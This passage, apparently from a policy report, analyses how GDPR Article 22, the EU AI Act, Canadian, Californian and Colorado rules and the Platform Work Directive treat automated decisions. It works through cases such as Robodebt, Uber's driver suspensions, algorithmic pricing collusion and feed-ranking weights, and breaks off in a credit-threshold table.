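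The British test would probably give the same answer as Article 22, with a little more certainty, because the recommendation comes entirely from profiling. In California the clerk fails the second requirement. The clerk has no time to open the file and so doesn't analyze other relevant information, and the authority given in the handbook doesn't make up for that.

The clerk makes no difference under Colorado's 2024 wording, because the score assists in the decision and could alter it, or under the AI Act, because the model profiles people. Both reasons would still hold if the lender replaced the clerk with an experienced officer who spent an hour on each file.

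| Test | What settles it | Clerk with two minutes a file | Officer who studies each file | Result if the test applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, for the lender | Whether human involvement is more than a token | Probably applies | Doesn't apply | Automation forbidden without an exception |
| GDPR Article 22, for an outside bureau | Whether the lender draws strongly on the score | Applies | Depends on the weight the officer gives the score | The bureau needs an exception too |
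| UK Article 22A | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Probably applies | Doesn't apply | Automation generally allowed, with safeguards |
| California | What the reviewer knows, analyses and can change | Applies | Doesn't apply | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | Whether the output assists and could alter the decision | Applies | Applies | Notice, appeal, and care to avoid discrimination |
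| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | For a listed use, whether the system profiles people | High-risk | High-risk | Duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 |

### Adding a reviewer to avoid the rule

The first four rows give the lender a reason to employ someone like this clerk. The lender could write a job description that gives the clerk authority, run a one-day course on reading the score, and put a link to the file on the screen. An inspector who checked only the documents would find a competent reviewer with access to the evidence and the power to refuse. To discover that the clerk is a reviewer in name only, the inspector would need to know how long each file stays open, whether the clerk ever looks beyond the score, and what happens to clerks who overrule the software. California's test comes closest to requiring these facts, because it depends on what reviewers do as well as what they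 are allowed to do.

Applicants can be worse off when a person reviews refusals in name only than when the lender openly automates them. A lender that admits its refusals are automatic must rely on an exception, usually contract or consent, and offer human intervention to anyone who wants it. A lender with a nominal reviewer can reply that a person has already decided, and the applicant then loses the right to a real review.

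How much a firm gains by pretending that a person made a decision depends on how the law treats automated decisions. In the EU, a lender that succeeds in the pretence escapes a prohibition. In Britain, it avoids only having to provide safeguards, some of which a sensible lender might offer anyway, so the temptation should be weaker. A firm gains nothing where the same rules apply whether or not a person is involved.

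That seems a strong argument for tests like Colorado's, but they have two drawbacks. They place the same duties on a lender whose officers make the decisions as on one whose clerk approves every output, so a lender can't reduce its duties by giving people more authority. They also cover a great many systems, because an officer who glances at a score and then spends an hour on the file has still used an output that could alter the decision.

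Article 6(3) makes a different kind of avoidance possible, through how a product is described. The provider, the company that develops the system, is the first to assess whether the system is exempt. It could describe the lender's text generator as a tool that prepares files for assessment, which would be fair if the generator only translated or indexed documents. But the summary that left out an applicant's medical bills determined the outcome of the case, even if summarizing sounded like a preparatory task. If the generator also evaluates the applicant's finances, it is profiling and the exemption no longer applies. A generator that only selects and shortens information is harder to classify as exempt or not.

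After SCHUFA, a bureau could also use its contracts to make customers promise not to rely mainly on the score. The promise would help the bureau only to the extent that customers kept it, because whether the judgment applies depends on how they use the score.

### The dispute over rewriting Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. (The new AI Act dates come from a separate part of the package, which moved faster.) The article's opening, which now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, would instead list the circumstances in which a firm may make them. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

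The second change matters more. At present a contract justifies automation only if the automated decision is "necessary", and the Working Party took this to mean that no less intrusive method would work. A lender whose officers decided every application by hand until last year would struggle to meet that standard. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes the Commission's explanation that firms need legal certainty and that the possibility of a human decision should not prevent an automated one. A firm with several equally effective automated methods would have to use the least intrusive, but it would no longer have to compare them with a human officer. Since loans, insurance policies and jobs all involve contracts, the exception could cover a large share of the decisions that Article 22 was written for.

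European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, objected to both changes. Its *Assessment of the first draft* says the rewrite weakens the article's structure and warns that firms could justify automated decisions more easily wherever a contract is involved. The warning about contracts seems right. The objection to the new opening is less clear-cut, because a list of the only permitted cases still forbids all others, though people would lose a right they can cite by name in a complaint.

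The Commission's version has some merit. A lender that could lawfully automate its decisions would have less reason to hire a nominal reviewer, and its applicants would keep the right to human intervention, which the contract exception includes. This would bring the EU closer to the British model. But lenders whose officers really decide could dismiss them, so whether applicants gained would depend on how many lenders employ such officers and how many now use nominal reviewers.

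The first draft from the Council, which represents the member states, removed the amendment in February 2026 and left Article 22 as it was. EDRi welcomed this and urged governments to reject any reopening of the article. By June the amendment was back in a different form. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) appears to restore the right not to be subject to automated decisions while keeping the wider contract exception. It also keeps the safeguards that let people obtain human intervention and contest a decision. The draft would excuse firms with simple, low-risk dealings, such as a craftsman with a few clients, from telling people about some uses of their data, but this exemption would not cover firms that make solely automated decisions.

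*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors failed to agree on a compromise on 7 October and settled the Council's negotiating position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's complaints included the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on how often websites may ask about cookies. At least two further drafts came between June and the final vote, so the June wording on Article 22 may not have survived. Anyone attributing that wording to the Council would first need to check the agreed text, Council document 14756/26.

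Parliament has not adopted a position. Two of its committees published a joint draft in June. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil-liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the whole file. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and White confirms in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the Council can't begin before then. The heads of government had asked for agreement on all the simplification packages by the end of 2026, but the existing Article 22 will still be in force when that deadline passes.

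## Fixed-rule automation

Fixed-rule automation is software that applies rules people wrote in advance. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a typical case, the Dutch speeding fine. The law sets a fixed fine for driving, say, 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, and designers program this as a condition and an amount. A roadside camera records a car's speed and photographs its number plate. Police staff enter the data, and the collection agency's computer matches them to a person, checks the condition and sends the fine, without anyone at the agency considering whether the driver had a good reason.

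As with the lender's completeness check, whoever wrote the rule had already settled the outcome, perhaps years earlier. In general, people hand over a decision to a fixed rule when they write the rule, before any case arrives.

### How discretion moved to the designers

Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, depending partly on the impression the driver made. If the driver didn't pay the fine, a prosecutor could reduce it or drop the case, and a judge had the last word. A new system removed nearly all of this discretion. For example, the new law no longer allowed a smaller fine for a driver who could prove that a road sign was missing. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, though few did.

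Bovens and Zouridis found a slower version of the same change in Dutch student grants. Officials once decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and often knew the students personally. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and each time the agency automated a step, it had to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A 1986 law let the computer decide alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

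The discretion that officials lost went to the system's designers and the lawyers who worked with them. Laws contain vague terms, and a program needs a definition for each. In the student grant system, the designers coded the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Their reading applied to every student those rules covered, whereas an official who misread the rules would have got only their own files wrong.

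Mintzberg described how power moves from workers to the analysts who standardise their work. Bovens and Zouridis add that in government, standardising work amounts to making law, so parliament should be able to check it. In the two cases they studied, politicians approved the new laws and paid for the computers, but never openly debated whether they wanted the change.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and began with a pilot in 2015. The software compared people's income in tax records with the income they had reported while on benefits. As IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* explains, it averaged a person's yearly income and applied the average to their fortnightly payments. (A lawyer quoted there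 points out that Robodebt was not technically an AI system.)

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

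| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

The false debt comes to 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, out of A$6,500 in benefits. This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

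Averaging can also miss real debts. If someone on benefits all year earns A$200 in every second fortnight and reports none of it, they are overpaid by A$650. Their average is A$100 a fortnight, which the rule allows, so the software finds no debt. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, makes a similar point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, noting that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours and that students' academic year doesn't match the tax year.

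The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of roughly A$4,000 each, according to Broker Daily's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the inquiry also found that the scheme was known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law.

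The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and recalls thinking that "they can't possibly have done that" (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019.

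### Uber's driver accounts

A fixed rule can cause problems even when its data are correct. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and the Dutch data protection authority found that it permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The software may have used prediction to detect fraud, but it followed a fixed rule when it blocked an account for suspected fraud or a low rating. *Automated decisions* (2026), by France's data protection authority, CNIL, describes a "complete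 absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority concluded that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions and had told drivers too little about the automation.

Uber disputes much of this. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

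That number covers one reason for deactivation in one of the five years, so it is a poor guide to how many drivers lost income. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the regulator has not published a total either. Rijo puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. Uber's argument about permanent deactivations could matter a good deal in court, but it seems to barely address the automatic suspensions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and there was no final court decision as of 8 October, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

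### The rules that fit

The people who write a fixed rule decide its cases in advance, so the first safeguard is to check their legal authority before the software runs. The Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, with any legal advice attached. It also recommended that agencies finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. Otherwise, agencies could leave unwelcome advice in draft while the software keeps running.

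Publishing the rule lets outsiders check it too. Bovens and Zouridis recommend putting an agency's decision trees and checklists online, and the Royal Commission wanted independent experts to be able to examine business rules and algorithms. Robodebt's averaging formula fits on one line, and many benefits advisers could have explained what was wrong with it. Fraud detection rules are harder to publish because they would also help people avoid detection. Giving an independent auditor access to them seems a reasonable compromise.

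Before launch, designers should test the rule on deliberately chosen unusual cases. A random sample containing mostly steady earners could have made averaging look fairly good. A better test would start from a statement that must always be true, such as "a person who reported all their earnings owes nothing", and look for cases where the rule breaks it. The worker who lost a job halfway through the year is one. Frontline staff know many such cases, which is one reason to follow the Royal Commission's advice and consult them while designing a new programme.

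People also need to be told when software is making a decision about them. The Royal Commission asked departments to explain on their websites, in plain language, how the process works. For someone with a false debt, a general explanation is less useful than the figures used to calculate the debt. If a letter said "we assumed you earned A$1,000 in the first two weeks of March", the recipient would know what to dispute.

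When an outcome could do serious harm, someone should review the case before it takes effect. A driver who wins an appeal after three weeks has still gone three weeks without that income. If fraud is under way, a short automatic block may be justified, provided someone reviews it quickly. IDM's article takes the main message of the Robodebt report to be that there should have been a human in the loop. That seems only half right, because a reviewer who saw only the averaged income would have found the arithmetic correct and approved the debt. The reviewer would have needed payslips, and permission to reject the method itself. (Reviewers who approve everything are a wider problem.)

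An agency that finds an error in a rule should correct every affected case at once. An official's mistake may be isolated, but a faulty rule repeats its error wherever the same facts occur. In Schneider's account of Robodebt, many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme carried on. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but people who didn't know they could appeal still had their debts. It would be better to suspend the rule after the first such decision, recalculate every case it had settled, and repay people without waiting for them to complain. This requires a record of the data and the version of the rule behind each outcome.

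### Canada's graded requirements

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies many of these rules to federal departments. It covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, including rule-based ones, and sorts them into four levels by impact. The table lists some requirements from the 2023 text. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, so details may have changed.

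| Level | Impact | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | Moderate | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III | High | At least one expert | A person must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

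At every level, departments must consult their lawyers from the start, test the system, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a decision. The 2023 text does not explicitly require departments to reopen all past cases when one of them exposes a faulty rule.

A department finds a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and another 41 about safeguards are worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80 per cent on safeguards may take 15 per cent off its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent of the maximum, is at level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and moves it to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The instructions also tell departments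 to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so a department can get a lower risk score by not finding out.

The directive has another gap that particularly affects fixed rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that automates calculations or applies straightforward criteria set in law, such as a minimum age of 18. This makes sense if the code follows the law, but a department running something like Robodebt could have described averaging as a mere calculation and skipped the assessment. Whether the exemption applied would depend on whether the law allowed averaging, and in Australia it did not.

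### When fixed rules do better than officials

The officials whom software replaced were not always fair. Bovens and Zouridis report that Dutch grant officials once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford one could pay for their own education. A fixed-rule program uses only the data its rules specify, so a chance sighting like this would not affect its decision. Designers could still write the sewing rule into a program, where it would apply to every girl, but anyone who read the code would find it, whereas the same prejudice in the minds of a hundred officials would be much harder to detect.

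There is some evidence that decisions also improve. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much, so automating part of a decision may be worse than automating all of it. *Digital discretion*, a review of research on technology and frontline officials, suggests that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

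The case for fixed rules is strongest when the law already takes the form "if this, then that" and the data record the fact the law depends on. Speed limits meet both conditions, since the offence depends on how fast the car was going and the camera measures that. Robodebt did not meet the second, because the law relied on fortnightly earnings and the software used an annual total.

The designers of even a good rule won't foresee every case, like the missing road sign. For unforeseen cases, Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let people ask for an exception because of their circumstances. These clauses bring back some discretion, and with it some risk of bias, but only when people ask. The agency can also require written reasons for each exception.

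Inspecting a rule also helps only if someone with the power to stop it acts on the findings. Robodebt's rule was about as easy to inspect as a rule can be, yet it stayed in use for almost three years after the criticism in late 2016.

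## Optimisation

A fixed rule specifies the result for each kind of case, so anyone who reads it can work out what will happen. An optimiser has no such rule, only a measure for scoring the options. In general form, it chooses *x* to maximise

*w*₁·*g*₁(*x*) + *w*₂·*g*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ·*g*ₙ(*x*)

while keeping *x* within set limits, or constraints. Here *x* stands for whatever the system controls, such as a price or the order of posts in a feed. Each *g* measures how well a choice serves one goal, each weight *w* fixes how much that goal counts, and the whole sum is the objective. People choose the goals, weights and limits, and the system chooses among the options. The lender's optimiser is a simple case, with one goal (expected profit) and a cap on expected losses.

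Weights allow trade-offs between goals that limits rule out. If a delivery company gives its couriers' safety a weight, a large enough saving in time can outweigh any risk to them. A goal that nobody measures effectively has a weight of zero. If the company instead sets a maximum speed, that limit applies however much time couriers would save by exceeding it.

### Two posts and one weight

Suppose a social media feed ranks two posts by adding the predicted chance that a user will click on each post to the predicted chance that they will reply to it.

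| | Holiday photos | Argument about a new road |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click | 30% | 20% |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 2% | 8% |
| Score if a reply counts as much as one click | 0.30 + 0.02 = **0.32** | 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 |
| Score if a reply counts as much as five clicks | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.40 = **0.60** |

With equal weights, the photos rank first. When the company raises the weight on replies to five, the argument ranks first, although the posts and predictions are the same. The order changes once the weight on replies is more than about 1.7 times the weight on clicks.

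Whoever decided that a reply should count as much as five clicks made a policy decision. It applies to every user, and it favours posts that people argue about over posts that they simply enjoy. The company can measure how many extra replies the new weight produces, but it can't determine from data whether a reply is worth five clicks. It could test which weight keeps people on the site longest, but it would then have chosen time on the site as its goal and would have to defend that choice instead.

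Facebook made a similar choice in 2017, when its ranking formula began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021). The company later cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

At the lender, somebody still loads the new credit limits into customers' accounts. A feed's rankings take effect as soon as the system computes them, so the last decision a person makes is the choice of weights.

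### Why there is no single decision to review

If a chain of 500 petrol stations uses software that changes each station's price ten times a day, the software makes 5,000 price changes daily. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 83 hours to check one day's changes, and would learn very little, because a rise of one cent looks reasonable and another price replaces it within a few hours. Overcharging would show in the average margin over several months.

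The same problem arises when software shares out work. A dispatch system might give an order to one courier because she is forty metres closer to the restaurant than another. If the second courier loses most of these close decisions, his pay could fall by a fifth without any one assignment looking wrong. The assignments also depend on each other, like the lender's credit limits, so a reviewer who moved one order to him would change how the system should assign the next few.

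Article 22 of the GDPR is a poor fit for optimisation systems because a single assignment or a one-cent price change would rarely have a significant enough effect to qualify. The combined effect of many such changes might be significant enough, but no one made a decision about that combined effect.

### Software that learned to keep prices high

An optimiser can also find a strategy that its owners never considered. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested simple pricing programs that competed in simulated markets. The main experiment had two sellers, each with 15 possible prices. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. At first it picked prices at random. After each period it used the profit it had made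 to correct one entry in the table, and over time it relied more on the prices that had worked best. Each program's objective was its own profit. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

They nevertheless learned to charge more than competing sellers would. The researchers measured the effect with

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

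which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the sellers act together as a monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent. For example, if each seller would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, a Δ of 80 per cent means that each earned 140.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly designed software might fail to find a lower price that would be more profitable. But these programs had learned to punish price cuts. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level, which made undercutting unprofitable. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could no longer punish price cuts, most of the extra profit disappeared.

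Δ also fell when the programs gave less weight to future profit. In the main experiment, each program valued profit in the next period at 95 per cent of profit now. At a weight of 35 per cent, Δ fell to 16 per cent. It rose slightly at still lower weights, probably because the change also disrupted learning. The weight is part of the objective, and most managers would probably leave it to an engineer, yet it largely determined whether customers paid a competitive price.

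The experiment's main weakness is that the programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would be 97 years if prices changed hourly. But prices began to rise much earlier, and Calvano and colleagues deliberately used a slow method. Substantial collusion also persisted with three or four sellers, though it weakened as the number of sellers grew.

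*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software arrived. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, and the researchers tried to correct for this by using adoption decisions at the stations' headquarters.

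In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues compared areas with exactly two competing petrol stations. Margins didn't change where only one station had adopted the pricing software, but rose by 28 per cent where both had. An increase of that size would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to a little over 10. In their 2021 draft, they found no increase at stations without competitors. If the software had only helped stations to judge demand better, one would expect a local monopolist to gain too. The pattern fits softer competition better, but it can't show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts, as the programs in the simulation did.

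### RealPage and the new pricing laws

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and it is unclear whether two programs that separately learn to avoid a price war have made an agreement. A case is easier to bring when competitors use the same software.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company. They alleged that competing landlords supplied private data on their rents and leases, which the software pooled to recommend rents to all of them. Landlords could set the software to accept its recommendations automatically.

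The department proposed a settlement in November 2025, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The software would no longer be able to use competitors' private data when calculating a rent, and any private data used to train RealPage's models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that held back price cuts or brought competitors' prices into line. These terms would restrict what goes into the optimiser and how it works, but landlords could still use it to maximise their revenue.

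California and New York passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's law bars firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. New York's law bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from several owners. The laws seem well aimed at arrangements like the one alleged against RealPage, but neither clearly covers two petrol stations that each run their own learning software and watch each other's public prices.

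### Work and pay on platforms

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire and dismiss workers, assign tasks and set pay, and how the practice has spread from food delivery to cleaning, care work and translation.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) regulates this software directly. It covers systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting workers, including who gets each assignment and what it pays. A platform can't avoid these rules by having a person approve the software's choices, as it might under Article 22 of the GDPR.

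The directive reserves only some decisions for people.

| Decision | Must a human take it? | What the worker can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a job or setting its price | No | An explanation, and a review on request |
| Refusing to pay for completed work | Not expressly | Written reasons, and a review on request |
| Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract | Yes | Written reasons by the day it takes effect, and a review on request |
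| Anything equally harmful | Yes | The same |

Platforms have two weeks to answer a request for review. The rights to an explanation and review don't cover workers who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms.

Requiring a person to decide suspensions makes sense, because they are rare and serious enough for someone to examine each one. Uber's automatic suspensions of drivers would have been an obvious target for such a rule. Requiring a person to approve every food order would achieve nothing. But some cases fall between these two. If a dispatch system gradually cuts a courier's offers from twenty a day to two, the courier loses nearly as much as from a suspension, even though the account stays open. A court could treat this as equally harmful, but it would first have to identify a decision and attribute it to someone.

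Other parts of the directive deal better with gradual effects. Platforms must disclose the main parameters their systems use and the relative importance of each, by a worker's first day and again before changes that affect working conditions. At least every two years, they must evaluate with workers' representatives how the systems' decisions affect people. The staff who oversee the systems need the authority to override them and protection from dismissal for doing so. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. Platforms also must not use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

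Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time; Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and about ten more states had finished consultations or published plans (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Germany had not published a draft law by late September (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

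The delay matters because a directive binds governments. Until a state passes its own law, a courier there generally can't rely on the directive in a case against a private platform.

Workers in the other 23 states can still use the GDPR to ask for their data. Six Uber drivers did this to find out how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose some of what they wanted. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposed GDPR amendments to this case. According to the study, a company could more easily refuse such a request under the amendments by claiming that the worker really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. If so, many workers could lose some of their current access before they gain the new rights.

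### Rules for goals, weights and limits

People decide the policy when they set the objective, so they should have to disclose that objective. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, partly requires this for feeds and other recommender systems. Under Article 27, platforms must state in their terms and conditions the main parameters behind their recommendations, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms that offer several ways of ranking must let users switch between them easily.

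But a description in words can leave out what matters. In the feed example, "we give replies more weight than clicks" is true whether a reply counts as 1.5 clicks, which puts the photos first, or five, which puts the argument first. A company could switch from one to the other without changing its disclosure. Publishing the exact weights would solve this, but would also help spammers write posts that score well. A reasonable compromise is to give auditors the weights and a dated record of every change, and to tell the public how each important change affected the mix of posts people see.

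Some disclosures don't mention the system's objective. Under another New York law, many sellers must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A customer who reads it still doesn't know whether the software was designed to find the highest price they would pay or a discount that would bring them back. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment tried to maximise their own profit, as most firms do, so even full disclosure of that objective would have revealed nothing unusual.

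Hard limits are better for anything that people don't want the system to trade away, such as a courier's minimum hourly pay or maximum working time. However, an optimiser often ends up right at a limit. If a dispatch system can save money by making couriers work longer, a cap of eleven hours may well produce many eleven-hour days. Whoever sets the cap should therefore choose a number that would be acceptable as the normal result.

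Audits should look at outcomes over time, because single choices reveal little. An auditor could compare couriers' hourly earnings before and after a change in weights, or the margins of stations with and without pricing software. For software that learns, a regulator could adapt a test from the simulations by running copies of the competing programs, forcing one to cut its price, and checking whether the others punish it. The Platform Work Directive's two-year interval seems long for systems whose owners can change a weight in an afternoon. The DSA requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, and an extra check after each major change to the objective would be even more useful.

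People can also have a right to opt out of the optimiser's choice. Article 38 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. The option helps only if people can find it and it stays on once they select it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop the apps from switching users back to the profiled feed.

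An alternative feed still has an objective of some kind. Showing the newest posts first favours people who post constantly. But an alternative feed does let users escape a particular company's weights. The right to opt out works much less well for prices and jobs. A driver who needs petrol can't opt out of the station's price, and a courier who refuses the dispatch system gets no orders. Rules for those systems have to rely mostly on limits and audits.

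### The AI Act's exemption for performance optimisation

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, as high-risk if they are safety components and the product needs an outside safety assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed this category. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for aspects of performance optimisation, convenience and similar functions that are unrelated to safety. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system still counts as high-risk if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The law firm Cooley says the aim is to prevent companies from having to classify too many products as high-risk.

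This seems sensible for most products. Software that dims a screen to save power doesn't need the same checks as software that controls a brake. Article 6(1b) also stops a provider from avoiding the rules just by calling a dangerous system an optimiser.

The exemption's weak point is the phrase "failure or malfunctioning", because an optimiser can do harm while working exactly as designed. Suppose lift software closes the doors sooner to minimise waiting times. People who walk slowly may get hurt because nobody gave their safety a weight or set a minimum door time. Lift safety law would probably cover this case, but a less familiar risk might escape regulation, especially since the provider determines the system's intended purpose. The exemption would be sounder if regulators read "failure" to include harm from pursuing the stated objective too well, and expected providers to test for such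 harm before claiming the exemption.

The exemption is also narrower than its wording might suggest, because the AI Act separately lists high-risk uses, and these still include employment. A system that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits is therefore high-risk even if its provider describes it as optimising performance. A system that allocates tasks by distance alone may fall outside the list, though it can also determine how much a courier earns. Systems that rank ordinary feeds or set petrol prices are generally not on the list either, so the AI Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to them even without the exemption.

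## Prediction

A prediction is a model's estimate of an unknown fact or a future event, usually given as a score or a probability. Optimisers often depend on predictions. The social media feed, for example, had to estimate the chance of a click before it could rank its posts. Organisations also use predictions directly to decide how to treat people, as the lender does with its default model.

Before a prediction affects anyone, someone chooses what the model should predict, which score should trigger action, and how much weight the person in charge should give the result. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made all three choices for its child-welfare software. Since August 2016, the screeners who decide whether to investigate a report of neglect have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, or a label derived from it. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, explains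 that the model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years. A score of 18 or more generally leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. If the county dropped that default, its staff would again decide whether to investigate the highest-scoring families, without any change to the model.

### Where a threshold comes from

Suppose the lender earns *G* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on one that the borrower doesn't. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected profit from lending is

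(1 − *p*)·*G* − *p*·*L*

The lender should refuse when this is negative, which happens when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With a profit of 400 and a loss of 3,600, the threshold is 400/4,000, or 10 per cent. If the loss falls to 1,600, perhaps because the lender gets better at recovering debts, the threshold rises to 400/2,000, or 20 per cent.

| Applicant's probability of default | Expected profit if a default costs 3,600 | Expected profit if a default costs 1,600 |
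|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 240 |
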